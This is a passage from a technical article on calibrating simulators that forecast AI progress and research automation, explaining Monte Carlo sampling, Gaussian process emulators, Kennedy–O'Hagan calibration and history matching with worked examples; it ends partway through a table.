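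GATE and the Full Takeoff Model therefore make fewer assumptions about benchmarks than the AI Futures Model, but stronger ones about brains. The AI Futures Project argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence than brain comparisons about the compute AGI requires. That seems right for the next few years, when benchmarks measure the relevant skills directly, but it is less clear for a horizon of a century, where the trend is as far from any observation as the brain comparison is.

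### The case for fewer parameters

Kwa built his eight-parameter alternative in about 15 hours. He argues that complex models can be more accurate but are also more sensitive to modelling assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. Overfitting is mainly a risk for fitted parameters, and most of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model are judgements. But a forecaster who sets dozens of distributions by hand can't easily foresee what they imply together.

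His model replaces the coding formula, research taste and time horizons with two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E₅₀))

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the labour on each of these doubles when AI can do half the tasks. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI reaches that half, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, even 99% automation multiplies the research input by only 2.6, because compute accounts for most of that input.

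Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, and AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks. In his model, growth in compute and staff slows from 2029. He draws the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in a straight line to zero on each side. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

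In a simplified calculation, the date of near-full automation depends much more on v than on the share of work automated at the start. If that share were 37.5% and effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), automation would reach 99% in three years with 1/v = 1.5, the fastest value Kwa allows, and in 8.4 years with 1/v = 4.2, the slowest. Raising the starting share from 25% to 50%, with 1/v in the middle of its range, shortens the wait only from 6.3 years to 5.1. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, too, the date depends mostly on v and on β, the rate at which software improvements become harder to find, while the other parameters have modest effects.

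New data could quickly constrain v, the most influential parameter. In the same calculation, 77% of tasks would be automated after one year with the fastest value of v and 53% with the slowest. Labour on each remaining task would be 4.3 and 2.1 times its level without AI, respectively. Two good studies of the same kind, a year apart, might distinguish these cases. But they would determine only the product of v and the growth of log effective compute, so the forecast would still be uncertain if that growth later slowed.

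Kwa overstates his result when he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. To be conservative, he assumed that AI never automates every task and that the horizon doesn't grow superexponentially. But his model also fixes the form of the automation curve, and a different curve could give much later dates. His dates broadly agree with those of the AI Futures Model, which suggests that the extra detail in that model matters little for this question. The agreement doesn't test the assumptions that the two models share, including the Jones equation, effective compute as a single measure of capability, and an S-curve that turns it into automation.

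### Sampling from a prior and conditioning on data

A forecaster with judged distributions usually runs a Monte Carlo analysis. The computer draws N sets of parameters θ₁, …, θ_N from the prior, runs the simulator once with each, and reports the spread of the results. Every run counts equally, so the average forecast is:

(1/N) Σ η(t, θᵢ)

Conditioning on data gives each run a weight wᵢ proportional to the probability of the observations z if θᵢ were true:

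Σ wᵢ η(t, θᵢ), where wᵢ ∝ p(z | θᵢ) and the weights sum to one

Suppose the measured log2 horizon is 8.3 and the observation error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. One run of the simulator gives 8.8 for that date and another gives 10.3. Conditioning on the measurement gives the first run about 1,800 times the weight of the second. In a sample from the prior, the two runs have equal weight, although the second run's horizon is four times the measured value. If the forecaster also allows for a model discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio falls to about 40, because faults in the simulator may then make even a good set of parameters miss the data.

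Many modellers do something in between, which we can call anchoring. They choose one or more parameters so that every run starts from present conditions, as Epoch AI does with θ in GATE. Anchoring does not penalise a run for reaching those conditions by an implausible path or for diverging from later data.

The Full Takeoff Model mostly samples from the prior. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an analysis of 10,000 sets of parameters, which the results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, attributes to "Tom Davidson's beliefs". The median date for AGI is 2043, but 1% of the runs reach it by early 2025. That was a legitimate forecast when Davidson made it, but the published table still includes those runs, and anyone using it today should remove them.

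Davidson did apply one constraint from the past. If AGI requires X powers of ten more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap between 20% and 100% automation must be smaller than X. Excluding combinations of X and the gap that violate this constraint is the simplest form of conditioning, with weights of zero or one. It lowers the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 powers of ten and shortens the median crossing time from five years to four.

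The choice of observations can determine whether the forecast moves earlier or later. Conditioning only on the absence of AGI so far would remove the runs that reached it too early, which would move the median later by a few years at most. But the AI Futures Project notes that compute and algorithms have advanced faster than Davidson expected, and that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the new figures. Conditioning only on the absence of AGI would therefore move the forecast in the wrong direction, at least if the rest of the model is sound.

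GATE doesn't ordinarily produce a probability distribution. Epoch AI describes its outputs as forecasts conditional on the parameters the user enters, not as its own predictions. Users can also load a set in which every parameter is at its 5th or 95th percentile, but this doesn't give the 5th or 95th percentile of the outcome, because many independent parameters would rarely all be extreme at once. An optional feature lets the simulated investors update their beliefs about automation as they watch it happen. These updates use only simulated data, so they leave the user's own parameters as uncertain as before.

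The AI Futures Model combines anchoring with sampling. METR's record helps set the horizon trend, and the estimated coding speed-up fixes one point of the automation schedule. But the December post does not describe weighting the completed runs by how well they fit past data, so two forecasters can get different distributions from the same record. The median date for the automated coder is late 2030 with Eli Lifland's parameters and 2029 with Kokotajlo's.

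The developers do condition on a hypothetical future event, the arrival in 2027 of a superhuman coder, which is a stronger version of the automated coder. In 17% of all their simulations, research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is 35%. The same filtering would work with past observations, without any change to the sampled runs.

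Kwa's model also anchors its runs to the present and then samples. Kwa would like to test it on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and automation is the main effect in the model. Earlier data could still help estimate β and the returns to compute, but would be of little use for estimating v.

Among Epoch AI's other tools, only the *direct approach interactive model* clearly updates its central parameter on an observed outcome. It starts from a distribution for the effective compute that transformative AI would require, then adjusts that distribution because training runs of about 10^25 operations had not produced such AI. The adjustment uses a single fact, but it shows that a forecaster can condition on data without rebuilding the simulator.

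A forecaster who weights runs of the AI Futures Model would have to avoid counting evidence twice. The model's distribution for the present doubling time already reflects METR's horizon measurements, so weighting the runs by those measurements would make the result too certain. The forecaster could instead start from a wider prior that ignores the measurements, or weight the runs by evidence the fit has not used, such as a new study of coding speed.

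Weighting can also leave very few useful runs. If one run in a thousand comes close to the data, 10,000 runs yield about ten, too few for a reliable distribution. A run of the AI Futures Model takes around a second on the project's server, so collecting a thousand useful runs would require a million runs and take nearly 12 days, unless several machines shared the work.

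## Bayesian calibration and history matching with an emulator

Drawing parameter sets at random wastes computing time when few of the runs produce results close to the data. An emulator, which is a fast approximation of the simulator, avoids much of this waste. The forecaster runs the simulator a few hundred times and uses the emulator for the rest of the calibration. Whether an emulator is worth building depends mainly on the simulator's speed.

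Suppose a calibration needs the model's output at 100,000 parameter values. On one processor, that takes 28 hours if a run takes one second, and 694 days if a run takes ten minutes. Wilkinson, in *Bayesian Calibration of Expensive Multivariate Computer Experiments*, had 47 runs of a climate model that takes about two weeks per run. At that speed, 100,000 runs would have taken about 3,800 years.

Many simulators of AI progress are fast enough to need no emulator. The AI Futures Model, for example, takes around a second per run. An emulator could still help when very few parameter values are acceptable, because finding them by random sampling could take months. The emulator could screen candidates before the simulator runs them. An emulator would also help if developers added random events to their simulators, because each parameter value would then need many runs.

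No one appears to have published a model of AI progress calibrated with an emulator, so the AI examples below only show how the methods might apply to AI progress.

### Why state every error

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed their framework as an improvement on conventional calibration, which treats the fitted parameter values as true. A passage quoted in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* calls predictions made this way "plug-in" predictions. In the first section's example, the posterior for the growth of the time horizon had a mean of 2.8 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.45. A plug-in forecast leaves out this uncertainty, which alone amounts to 1.3 doublings three years ahead, a factor of 2.5 in the horizon.

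Kennedy and O'Hagan instead gave every source of error its own probability distribution and carried all of them into the prediction. Wilkinson warns that replacing the discrepancy δ with a larger observation error ε also misstates the uncertainty of the predictions, because measurement errors are usually independent, while a simulator that is too low at one date is probably too low at the next.

Suppose δ has a standard deviation of half a doubling at each of 20 dates. If a forecaster treats it as independent noise, its average over the record has a standard deviation of only 0.11 doublings, and the data seem to fix the simulator's overall level quite precisely. If every pair of values has a correlation of 0.9, the average has a standard deviation of 0.48 doublings, so 20 dates reduce the error only slightly compared with one.

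Many modellers do much less than this. *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 131 studies with cancer simulators. Only 87 gave any information about how they fitted the simulator, and only 27 used a formal measure of fit. In a similar review of 115 HIV simulators, 18% had been formally calibrated.

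### Building a Gaussian process emulator

O'Hagan sets two requirements for an emulator. At parameter values where the simulator has run, it should return the known output with no uncertainty. Everywhere else, it should give a plausible interpolation and a realistic statement of how far off that might be. A regression line usually fails the first test, and in O'Hagan's experience neural networks typically fail the second by understating the uncertainty. A well-fitted Gaussian process can meet both. Building one takes four steps:

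1. Choose parameter values that are spread across the plausible range. A common choice is a Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are runs and uses every interval once. The "maximin" version also keeps the closest points as far apart as possible.
2. Run the simulator at those values and record the outputs y.
3. Choose a prior mean μ, a prior variance σ² and a correlation function, which states how similar the outputs should be at two parameter values a distance d apart. A popular choice is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where a larger length scale ℓ means a smoother function.
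4. Condition the Gaussian process on the runs, which gives a mean m and a variance s² at any other parameter value.

The formulas for the last step are:

m(θ) = μ + c(θ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)

s²(θ) = σ² (1 − c(θ)ᵀ C⁻¹ c(θ))

The vector c(θ) holds the correlations between the new point and each run, and the matrix C holds the correlations among the runs.

With two runs, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a simulator has one parameter, and runs at θ = 0 and θ = 2 give outputs of 6 and 10, which are time horizons of 64 minutes and about 17 hours on the log2 scale. Let the prior mean be 8, the prior variance 4 and the correlation exp(−d²/2), so ℓ = 1.

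The point θ = 1 has a correlation of exp(−1/2) = 0.607 with each run, and the runs have a correlation of exp(−2) = 0.135 with each other. By symmetry, both runs get the same weight in predicting the output at θ = 1, which is 0.607/(1 + 0.135) = 0.534. One run's output is 2 below the prior mean and the other's is 2 above it, so the deviations cancel and the prediction is the prior mean, 8. The variance is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534) = 1.41, which gives a standard deviation of 1.19, or a factor of 2.3 in the horizon.

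A run at θ = 1 reduces the emulator's standard deviation to zero at that point and also reduces it at nearby values of θ. At θ = 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 0.84 to 0.27 regardless of the run's output. If the output is 8.6, the emulator's prediction at θ = 0.5 rises from 6.71 to 7.11.

The emulator extrapolates badly because, far from the runs, its prediction returns to the prior mean and its uncertainty grows to almost its full prior size. The outputs rose from 6 to 10 between the first two runs, but the emulator fitted to them predicts 8.3 at θ = 4, with a standard deviation of 1.98. A forecaster who expects a steady rise can replace the constant mean with a regression line, so that the Gaussian process models only departures from the line.

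The stated uncertainty also depends on the length scale. Raising ℓ from 1 to 2 would reduce the standard deviation at θ = 1 from 1.19 to 0.35, and two runs are too few to tell which value of ℓ is right. Modellers usually estimate ℓ from the runs. *Prior distributions for Gaussian processes in computer model emulation and calibration* (2025) proposes default priors for parameters like ℓ and reviews software that fits emulators.

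A simulator with many parameters needs more runs, but the number can still be manageable. O'Hagan notes that 200 points cover 25 dimensions very thinly but may fill five well enough. If only five of the 25 parameters have an appreciable effect on the output, the estimated length scales for the other 20 will be long, and those parameters will have little effect on the emulator's predictions. Andrianakis and colleagues began with 220 settings of 22 parameters. At the same ten runs per parameter, the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, would need 330 runs, which would take less than six minutes at one second each.

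Calibration usually requires an emulator to predict a path over time rather than a single number. A forecaster can build a separate emulator for each date or treat the date as another input. Wilkinson instead used principal component analysis to reduce each simulated path to a few numbers, and emulated those. His climate model produced two centuries of carbon dioxide levels from two uncertain parameters, and neighbouring years were so similar that building a separate emulator for each year would have been wasteful.

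These methods assume that small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the output, but some simulators of AI progress violate this. With superexponential growth, the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, and a Gaussian process can't describe an output that jumps to infinity. It would be easier to emulate the date at which the horizon reaches a given length, or to discard beforehand any parameter values that imply the horizon is already infinite.

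### The Kennedy and O'Hagan likelihood

Let z now be the whole list of observations, such as one log2 horizon for each AI model, and m(θ) the emulator's predictions for them. If all the errors are normal and independent of one another's source, their covariance matrices add:

S(θ) = Σₑ(θ) + Σ_δ + Σ_ε

The log-likelihood is then, up to a constant:

log L(θ) = −½ log |S(θ)| − ½ (z − m(θ))ᵀ S(θ)⁻¹ (z − m(θ))

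The last term penalises predictions that lie far from the data relative to the stated errors. The determinant |S(θ)| measures the overall size of those errors. Without the determinant, a forecaster could improve any fit just by assuming larger errors.

Each matrix comes from a different place. The emulator supplies Σₑ(θ), which is zero where the simulator has run and grows with distance from the runs. The measurement process supplies Σ_ε, for example from repeated refits of METR's data. For Σ_δ, Kennedy and O'Hagan used a second Gaussian process, so that the discrepancy varies smoothly. In a forecast over time, the entry for dates t and t′ could be:

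σ_δ² exp(−(t − t′)²/(2ℓ_δ²))

If the simulator is fast, Σₑ disappears and the simulator's own output replaces m(θ).

The original version of the method puts the simulator runs y and the observations z into a single normal distribution with this covariance matrix:

| | Runs y | Observations z |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs y** | K_yy | K_yz(θ) |
| **Observations z** | K_zy(θ) | K_zz(θ) + Σ_δ + Σ_ε |

The K blocks contain the emulator's prior covariances. If the forecaster fixes all the variances and length scales beforehand, this formula gives the same posterior for θ as the shorter one, because the probability of the runs y doesn't depend on the true θ. Otherwise, the observations also influence the emulator, and some statisticians prefer to fit the emulator to the runs alone. The original paper multiplied the simulator's output by an unknown factor, but Sung and Tuo note in *A review on computer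 model calibration* that most later work sets this factor to one.

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior up to a constant, which is rarely possible to calculate exactly. Forecasters therefore draw a sample with a Markov chain, a random walk through the parameter space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Metropolis–Hastings version, which Gramacy's textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* sets out for this problem, repeats three steps:

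1. From the current value θ, propose a nearby value θ′ at random.
2. Divide the prior times the likelihood at θ′ by the same product at θ.
3. If the ratio is above one, move to θ′. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and if the move fails, count θ again.

Suppose the observed value in the one-parameter example is 8.3, and the observation error and the discrepancy each have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a flat prior and symmetric proposals, a chain at θ = 1 accepts a proposed move to 0.5 about 45% of the time and a move to 0 only 1% of the time. Each step runs the emulator instead of the simulator, so 100,000 steps are practical even if the simulator takes hours per run.

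*Calibration and Sensitivity* describes the common simplification of fixing the variances and length scales at their most likely values and sampling only θ. This saves a good deal of time, but it treats the fixed values as if they were known exactly. With a short record, the size of the discrepancy may be among the most uncertain numbers in the calibration, so a forecaster should at least repeat the fit with several values of it.

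For each sampled θ, the forecaster predicts the simulator's output at the future date and adds the predicted discrepancy. With a Gaussian process for δ, this correction shrinks quickly. If the simulator was too low by 0.64 of a doubling at the last observation and ℓ_δ is one year, the correction based on that observation alone is 0.39 after one year, 0.09 after two and almost nothing after three. Beyond that, the forecast is the uncorrected simulator output, with the prior variance of the discrepancy added to its uncertainty. This is reasonable if the simulator's errors stay about the same size, but it understates them if they grow as AI moves further from the conditions that the data cover.

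The method is also very flexible, perhaps too flexible according to *Calibration and Sensitivity*, since a change in δ can make up for a wrong θ.

### Ruling out parameter values

Andrianakis and colleagues argue that such detailed probability calculations are often unwarranted, because a complex simulator may not represent reality well enough to justify them. They recommend history matching, which only looks for parameter values that the data can rule out. It needs the means and variances of the errors but not their full distributions. For one observation z, the implausibility of a parameter value is:

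I(θ) = |z − m(θ)| / √(s²(θ) + V_δ + V_ε)

V_δ and V_ε are the variances of the discrepancy and the observation error. The formula measures the distance between prediction and data in standard deviations. Modelers usually discard every θ for which this distance exceeds 3.

The cut-off comes from Friedrich Pukelsheim's theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. A good parameter value would therefore fail the test at most 5% of the time, even if the errors are far from normal. If the errors are normal, it would fail 0.3% of the time.

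In the one-parameter example, with an observation of 8.3 and the same errors as before, the results are:

| θ | Emulator's prediction | Its standard deviation | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

Only θ = 0 is ruled out. θ = 4 has the lowest implausibility, but this isn't evidence of a good fit, because the emulator's prediction there is mostly the prior mean and its uncertainty is large. Low implausibility can mean either a close match or a lack of nearby runs, which is why history matching calls the surviving values "non-implausible" rather than "plausible".

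Statisticians then run the simulator at some of the remaining values of θ, build a new emulator and apply the test again. They call each round a wave. If a second wave gives an output of 13 at θ = 4, the implausibility there rises to 6.6, which rules out that value too. Emulators usually improve from wave to wave because the runs are closer together in a smaller region, where the output also tends to vary more smoothly.

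A forecaster should start with the largest defensible error variances. They can easily reduce the variances in a later wave, but increasing them means starting again, because earlier waves may have discarded parameter values that larger variances would have kept. The forecaster can stop running waves once the emulator's variance is small compared with the other error variances, or once enough of the new runs fit the data.

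With several observations, the simplest rule discards a parameter value if its worst implausibility exceeds 3. This gets stricter as observations are added. With 18 independent normal errors, a good parameter value has about a 5% chance of failing at least one of the tests. Some modellers therefore use the second or third worst score. Another option is to combine all the observations, as Sung and Tuo describe:

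I²(θ) = (z − m(θ))ᵀ S(θ)⁻¹ (z − m(θ))

History matching compares this expression with a threshold, while the Kennedy and O'Hagan likelihood uses the same expression to calculate a probability. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables.

The combined version is better suited to AI benchmarks, but only if S includes the errors that AI models share. Suppose a simulated path lies one doubling above all of 20 measured horizons, each with a total error of half a doubling. If the errors are independent, I² is 80, above the threshold of 31, so the path is rejected. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, I² is only 7.6, because a single shared error could explain most of the misfit. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would discard parameter values that the data can't rule out.

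### An HIV model for Uganda

Andrianakis and colleagues applied the method to Mukwano, a simulator that follows the life histories, sexual partnerships and HIV infections of imaginary individuals. Its developers had previously fitted it by eye. It had 22 uncertain parameters, including contact rates in three periods and the chance of transmission. The simulator had to match 18 observations from a group of 25 villages in south-west Uganda, such as population size, HIV prevalence in 1992, 2001 and 2007, and the share of people with more than one partner.

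One run took between ten minutes and three hours. Because the simulator is random, the team ran it 100 times at each of the first 220 parameter values and emulated the average outputs. Even at ten minutes a run, this would have taken 153 days on one processor, but the team had a cluster of 240 processors. The team also added a term to the implausibility formula for the simulator's randomness, because reality corresponds to a single history, not an average.

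In the first wave, emulators for 16 of the 18 outputs passed their checks. The team left out the other two until a later wave, when they had become easier to emulate. History matching allows this because it rules out any parameter value that badly misses even one observation, however well that value fits the rest. This is a practical advantage over a likelihood, which has to use all the observations at once.

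The team then used the emulators to test a very large random sample of parameter values. They estimated that this would take about five hours on a laptop, compared with around 1,000 years using the simulator itself. In the first three waves, a parameter value passed if its worst implausibility was no more than 3. From the fourth wave, it also had to pass two other tests, one of which combined all the outputs.

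After nine waves, the remaining region was about one hundred-billionth of the original parameter space, so blind sampling would have had almost no chance of finding it. The team ran the model 500 more times with parameters from this region, and 65% of these runs matched all 18 observations within the stated errors. The first-wave runs had missed the HIV prevalence figures entirely.

Among the surviving values, the parameters also depended on one another. The simulator could match the number of new partnerships with a large group of highly active men and a low contact rate, or with a small group and a high rate, but not if both were high or both low. Similarly, in the earlier AI example, the data could determine only the product of two growth parameters. The team then sampled an approximate posterior within the surviving region. It was flat for nine of the 22 parameters, which means the 18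 observations contained almost no information about them.

The 65% figure shows that the search worked, but not that the simulator forecasts well, because the same 18 observations had guided the search. The figure also depends on the discrepancy. The team first set the discrepancy variance to 10% of the variance of the simulator's outputs, "for illustrative purposes", and later capped it at three times the observation variance. At the end, the team checked which errors mattered most and found that a cut in the simulator's randomness would have ruled out 55% of the remaining space, while the same cut in the discrepancy would have ruled out only 11%.

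*History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2016) also emulated how the simulator's randomness varied with the parameters, instead of using one average figure for it. This needed 43% fewer runs and took 70% of the time. The approach has since spread to larger simulators, including an epidemic model in *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE* (Vernon, Owen and colleagues, 2022).

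For AI simulators, history matching would probably rule out much less. The existing data could exclude many combinations of present growth rates, but parameters set purely by judgment, such as the horizon that an automated coder needs, would probably keep almost their whole range. Andrianakis and colleagues suggest running the simulator across the entire region of parameter values that remains. If all the forecasts lead to the same decision, the unidentified parameters don't matter for that decision. If the forecasts lead to different decisions, the results show what kind of data to collect next.

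### A posterior or an empty set

Bayesian calibration always returns a posterior, however badly the simulator fits, because the final step rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a simulator has only three possible parameter values, and their predictions miss an observation by six, seven and eight standard deviations. With equal prior probabilities and normal errors, the posterior gives 99.8% to the first value. That value still fits terribly, even though the posterior looks precise, and history matching would discard it along with the other two.

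An empty region can mean that the simulator is wrong, that the errors are larger than stated or that the program has a bug. Andrianakis and colleagues recommend increasing the discrepancy until some parameter values survive, which gives a rough measure of how wrong the simulator would have to be. Suppose the errors in the example have a total standard deviation of half a doubling before any discrepancy is added. The best value misses by three doublings, so it survives only if the discrepancy has a standard deviation of at least 0.87 doublings. A forecaster who thinks the simulator is unlikely to be that wrong should change it instead of increasing the discrepancy.

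The verdict is therefore only as reliable as the stated discrepancy, because history matching accepts any simulator if V_δ is large enough. History matching checks the fit automatically. A Bayesian forecaster can also detect a bad fit, but has to remember to simulate new data from the posterior and compare them with the real data.

Forecasts of AI usually need probabilities, which history matching doesn't provide. If 30% of the surviving parameter region leads to an automated coder by 2030, that doesn't mean the chance is 30%, because the share depends on the ranges and scales the forecaster chose for the parameters. Using the logarithm of a doubling time instead of the doubling time itself would change the share. The two methods therefore work best in sequence, with history matching ruling out implausible parameter values and Bayesian calibration then assigning probabilities to the rest.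 If no values survive history matching, there is no point in running the calibration.

### Emulating the likelihood, and doing without one

Some simulators are too slow to calibrate by brute force but fast enough to run tens of thousands of times. *Calibration of a Natural History Model of Bowel Cancer Progression* (Oakley and Youngman, 2014) calibrates one with 25 parameters and 30 outputs that takes one to two minutes per run. The paper emulates the log-likelihood, a single number that measures how well a run matches all the data, instead of building an emulator for each output.

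They first used three waves of 10,000 runs each to discard parameter values with a very low likelihood, which left 0.0001% of the original space. They then trained an emulator on 2,000 runs in that region and sampled from the posterior it implied. Finally, they ran the real simulator at the sampled values and gave each one this weight:

w = exp(f(θ) − m(θ))

Here f is the log-likelihood from the simulator run and m is the emulator's prediction of it. The weights correct the emulator's mistakes, so a fairly crude emulator is good enough as long as it doesn't miss a region where the likelihood is high. The emulator's predictions agreed well enough with the simulator by the eighth round of extra runs and refitting, and a ninth round confirmed the agreement.

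The forecaster can also use the weights to test assumptions about the discrepancy without running the simulator again. In Oakley and Youngman's case, allowing for some discrepancy mattered much more than getting its exact size right. When they assumed that the simulator was perfect, all but two of the runs had negligible weight, and neither of those two matched the data. Leaving out the discrepancy for just one of the four kinds of data, the stage of cancer at diagnosis, had the same effect. Doubling the discrepancy for all four kinds of data widened the range of parameter values but changed the outputs relatively little.

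A forecaster who weights runs of an AI simulator should look for the same warning sign. If two or three runs out of thousands carry nearly all the weight, the posterior will look very precise, but the cause may be a faulty simulator or observation errors set too small.

Simulation-based inference estimates the posterior from simulated data, without an explicit likelihood. Its simplest form, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data with each and keeps the values whose simulated data are close enough to the real data. Newer versions train a neural network on many pairs of parameter values and simulated data to turn a real data set into an approximate posterior.

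Simulation-based inference could suit AI benchmarks, because METR's measurement process is easier to simulate than to describe with a formula. A program could take a simulated path of capability, add a random discrepancy, generate passes and failures on tasks of uncertain length, and fit METR's curve to them. The simulated time horizons would then have asymmetric, correlated errors and a limit set by the longest task, without the modeller having to specify a covariance matrix. The method needs many runs, which is feasible with a simulator that takes one second per run.

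If the simulator is wrong, approximate Bayesian computation with a strict standard of closeness rejects every run, much like history matching. But forecasters often relax the standard until enough runs pass, and those runs may still fit the data poorly. A wrong simulator is even harder to notice with a neural network. The network is trained only on simulated data, so if the real data look different from anything in the training set, it has to extrapolate, and the posterior it returns can be both narrow and wrong. Before using that posterior, a forecaster should check whether the simulator can produce data that resemble the real record.

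## Can model discrepancy be separated from wrong parameter values?

A simulator can miss the data because its parameters θ have the wrong values, or because of the model discrepancy δ, the error that remains even at the best values. Observations alone can't show how much of a misfit comes from each, and O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives a very short proof. Call reality r(t), pick any parameter values at all, and define the discrepancy as whatever is left over:

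δ(t) = r(t) − η(t, θ)

The simulator's output and the discrepancy then add up to the true value at every date, so the fit is perfect. Even unlimited data would determine only this sum, not how much of it comes from the simulator and how much from the discrepancy.

Failing to separate the two hardly matters for predictions within the period that the data cover, but it matters for forecasts. Suppose the time horizon has risen by three doublings a year for three years. A simulator with that growth rate and no discrepancy fits exactly. So does a simulator that grows by 2.5 doublings a year, with a discrepancy that rises steadily from zero to 1.5 doublings. Two years later, the first forecast is 15 doublings above the starting point. The second is also 15 if the discrepancy keeps growing at the same rate, but only 12.5 if it has returned to zero. The difference of 2.5 doublings is a factor of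 almost six in the horizon.

Bayesian calibration divides the misfit according to the priors on θ and δ, so its answer is only as good as those priors.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied the problem with a simulator that has just one parameter. A machine turns effort x into work, and the simulator assumes that it does so at a constant efficiency β, so η = βx. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction:

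r(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6. The parameter β still has an exact physical meaning, since it is the slope of the real curve at zero effort, where friction disappears.

If a modeller ignores the discrepancy, calibration is just a matter of fitting a straight line through the origin. O'Hagan lists the resulting estimates of β, with their standard deviations in brackets:

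| Range of effort | 11 observations | 31 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.529 (0.011) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

For efforts from 0.1 to 4, the estimate is three standard deviations from the true value of 0.65 with 11 observations and more than six with 91, so more data make the modeller more confident in a wrong value. The one estimate close to 0.65 is there by chance, because unlimited data from the same range would give 0.605.

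The estimates also depend on where the observations are. With unlimited data, least squares gives an average of the machine's actual efficiency r(x)/x, weighted by x². The highest efforts, where friction is greatest, therefore count most. Similarly, if AI capabilities don't grow at a constant rate, the rate that best fits 2019 to 2024 will differ from the one that best fits 2019 to 2026, and more benchmarks from the same years won't remove the difference.

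Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a vague discrepancy term, a zero-mean Gaussian process. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer converged on a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, well within the observed range of 0 to 4, were accurate and improved with more observations. More observations in that range didn't improve predictions at an effort of 6. The prediction interval there was wide enough to be acceptable, but O'Hagan warns that predictions get worse further out.

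Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved more generally that, under some technical conditions, the method's predictions within the range of the data converge on reality even if its parameter estimates are unreasonable.

Calibration with the vague discrepancy term misses the true efficiency of 0.65 because the term's prior makes positive and negative discrepancies equally likely and small ones more likely than large ones. An efficiency of 0.65 requires a discrepancy that is negative at every effort and reaches −0.43 at an effort of 4. An efficiency of 0.57 requires a discrepancy that stays between about +0.05 and −0.11, which is more likely under the prior.

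### Adding knowledge about the discrepancy

To recover the true value, the modeller has to say something about the friction. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan imposed four constraints on the Gaussian process:

- δ(0) = 0, because the machine does no work without effort.
- δ′(0) = 0, because friction is negligible at very low effort.
- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, because losses grow as effort increases.

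The constraint on the slope of δ(x) at zero links β to the real machine. Differentiating r(x) = βx + δ(x) at zero effort gives r′(0) = β + δ′(0), so if δ′(0) is zero, β must equal the slope of the real curve there. Calibration with realistic priors of this kind recovered the true efficiency.

Extrapolation requires even more knowledge. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.00 units of work. Without a correction for friction, the biased estimate of 0.571 predicts 3.43 and the true efficiency of 0.65 predicts 3.90. The wrong value forecasts better because it partly makes up for the missing friction. Finding the right value therefore improves a forecast only if the modeller also knows roughly how the discrepancy continues beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

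AI forecasters could use a similar constraint. If a simulator of AI research leaves out automation by AI, the resulting discrepancy should be close to zero in the early 2020s, when AI did very little research, and then become increasingly positive. A forecaster could build this into the prior and use data from the early years to estimate the other parameters. But few AI models from those years have measured horizons, and the constraint would be wrong if something else changed at about the same time, such as the amount of reinforcement learning in training.

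### Forecasting from the rising phase

O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling down. The object heats up, reaches a peak and cools. The simulator and the real temperature are:

η(t, θ) = θ₁ t exp(−θ₂t)

r(t) = 10t (1 + t²/10)^(−1.5)

The parameter θ₁ is the initial heating rate, which is really 10, and θ₂ controls the cooling. O'Hagan fitted the simulator to 91 observations from each of three periods, again without a discrepancy term:

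| Period of the data | Heating rate θ₁ | Time of the peak | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 (0.11) | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.42 (1.55) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 (0.13) | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 (0.19) | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.85 (0.08) |
| Truth | 10 | 2.24 | 12.17 |

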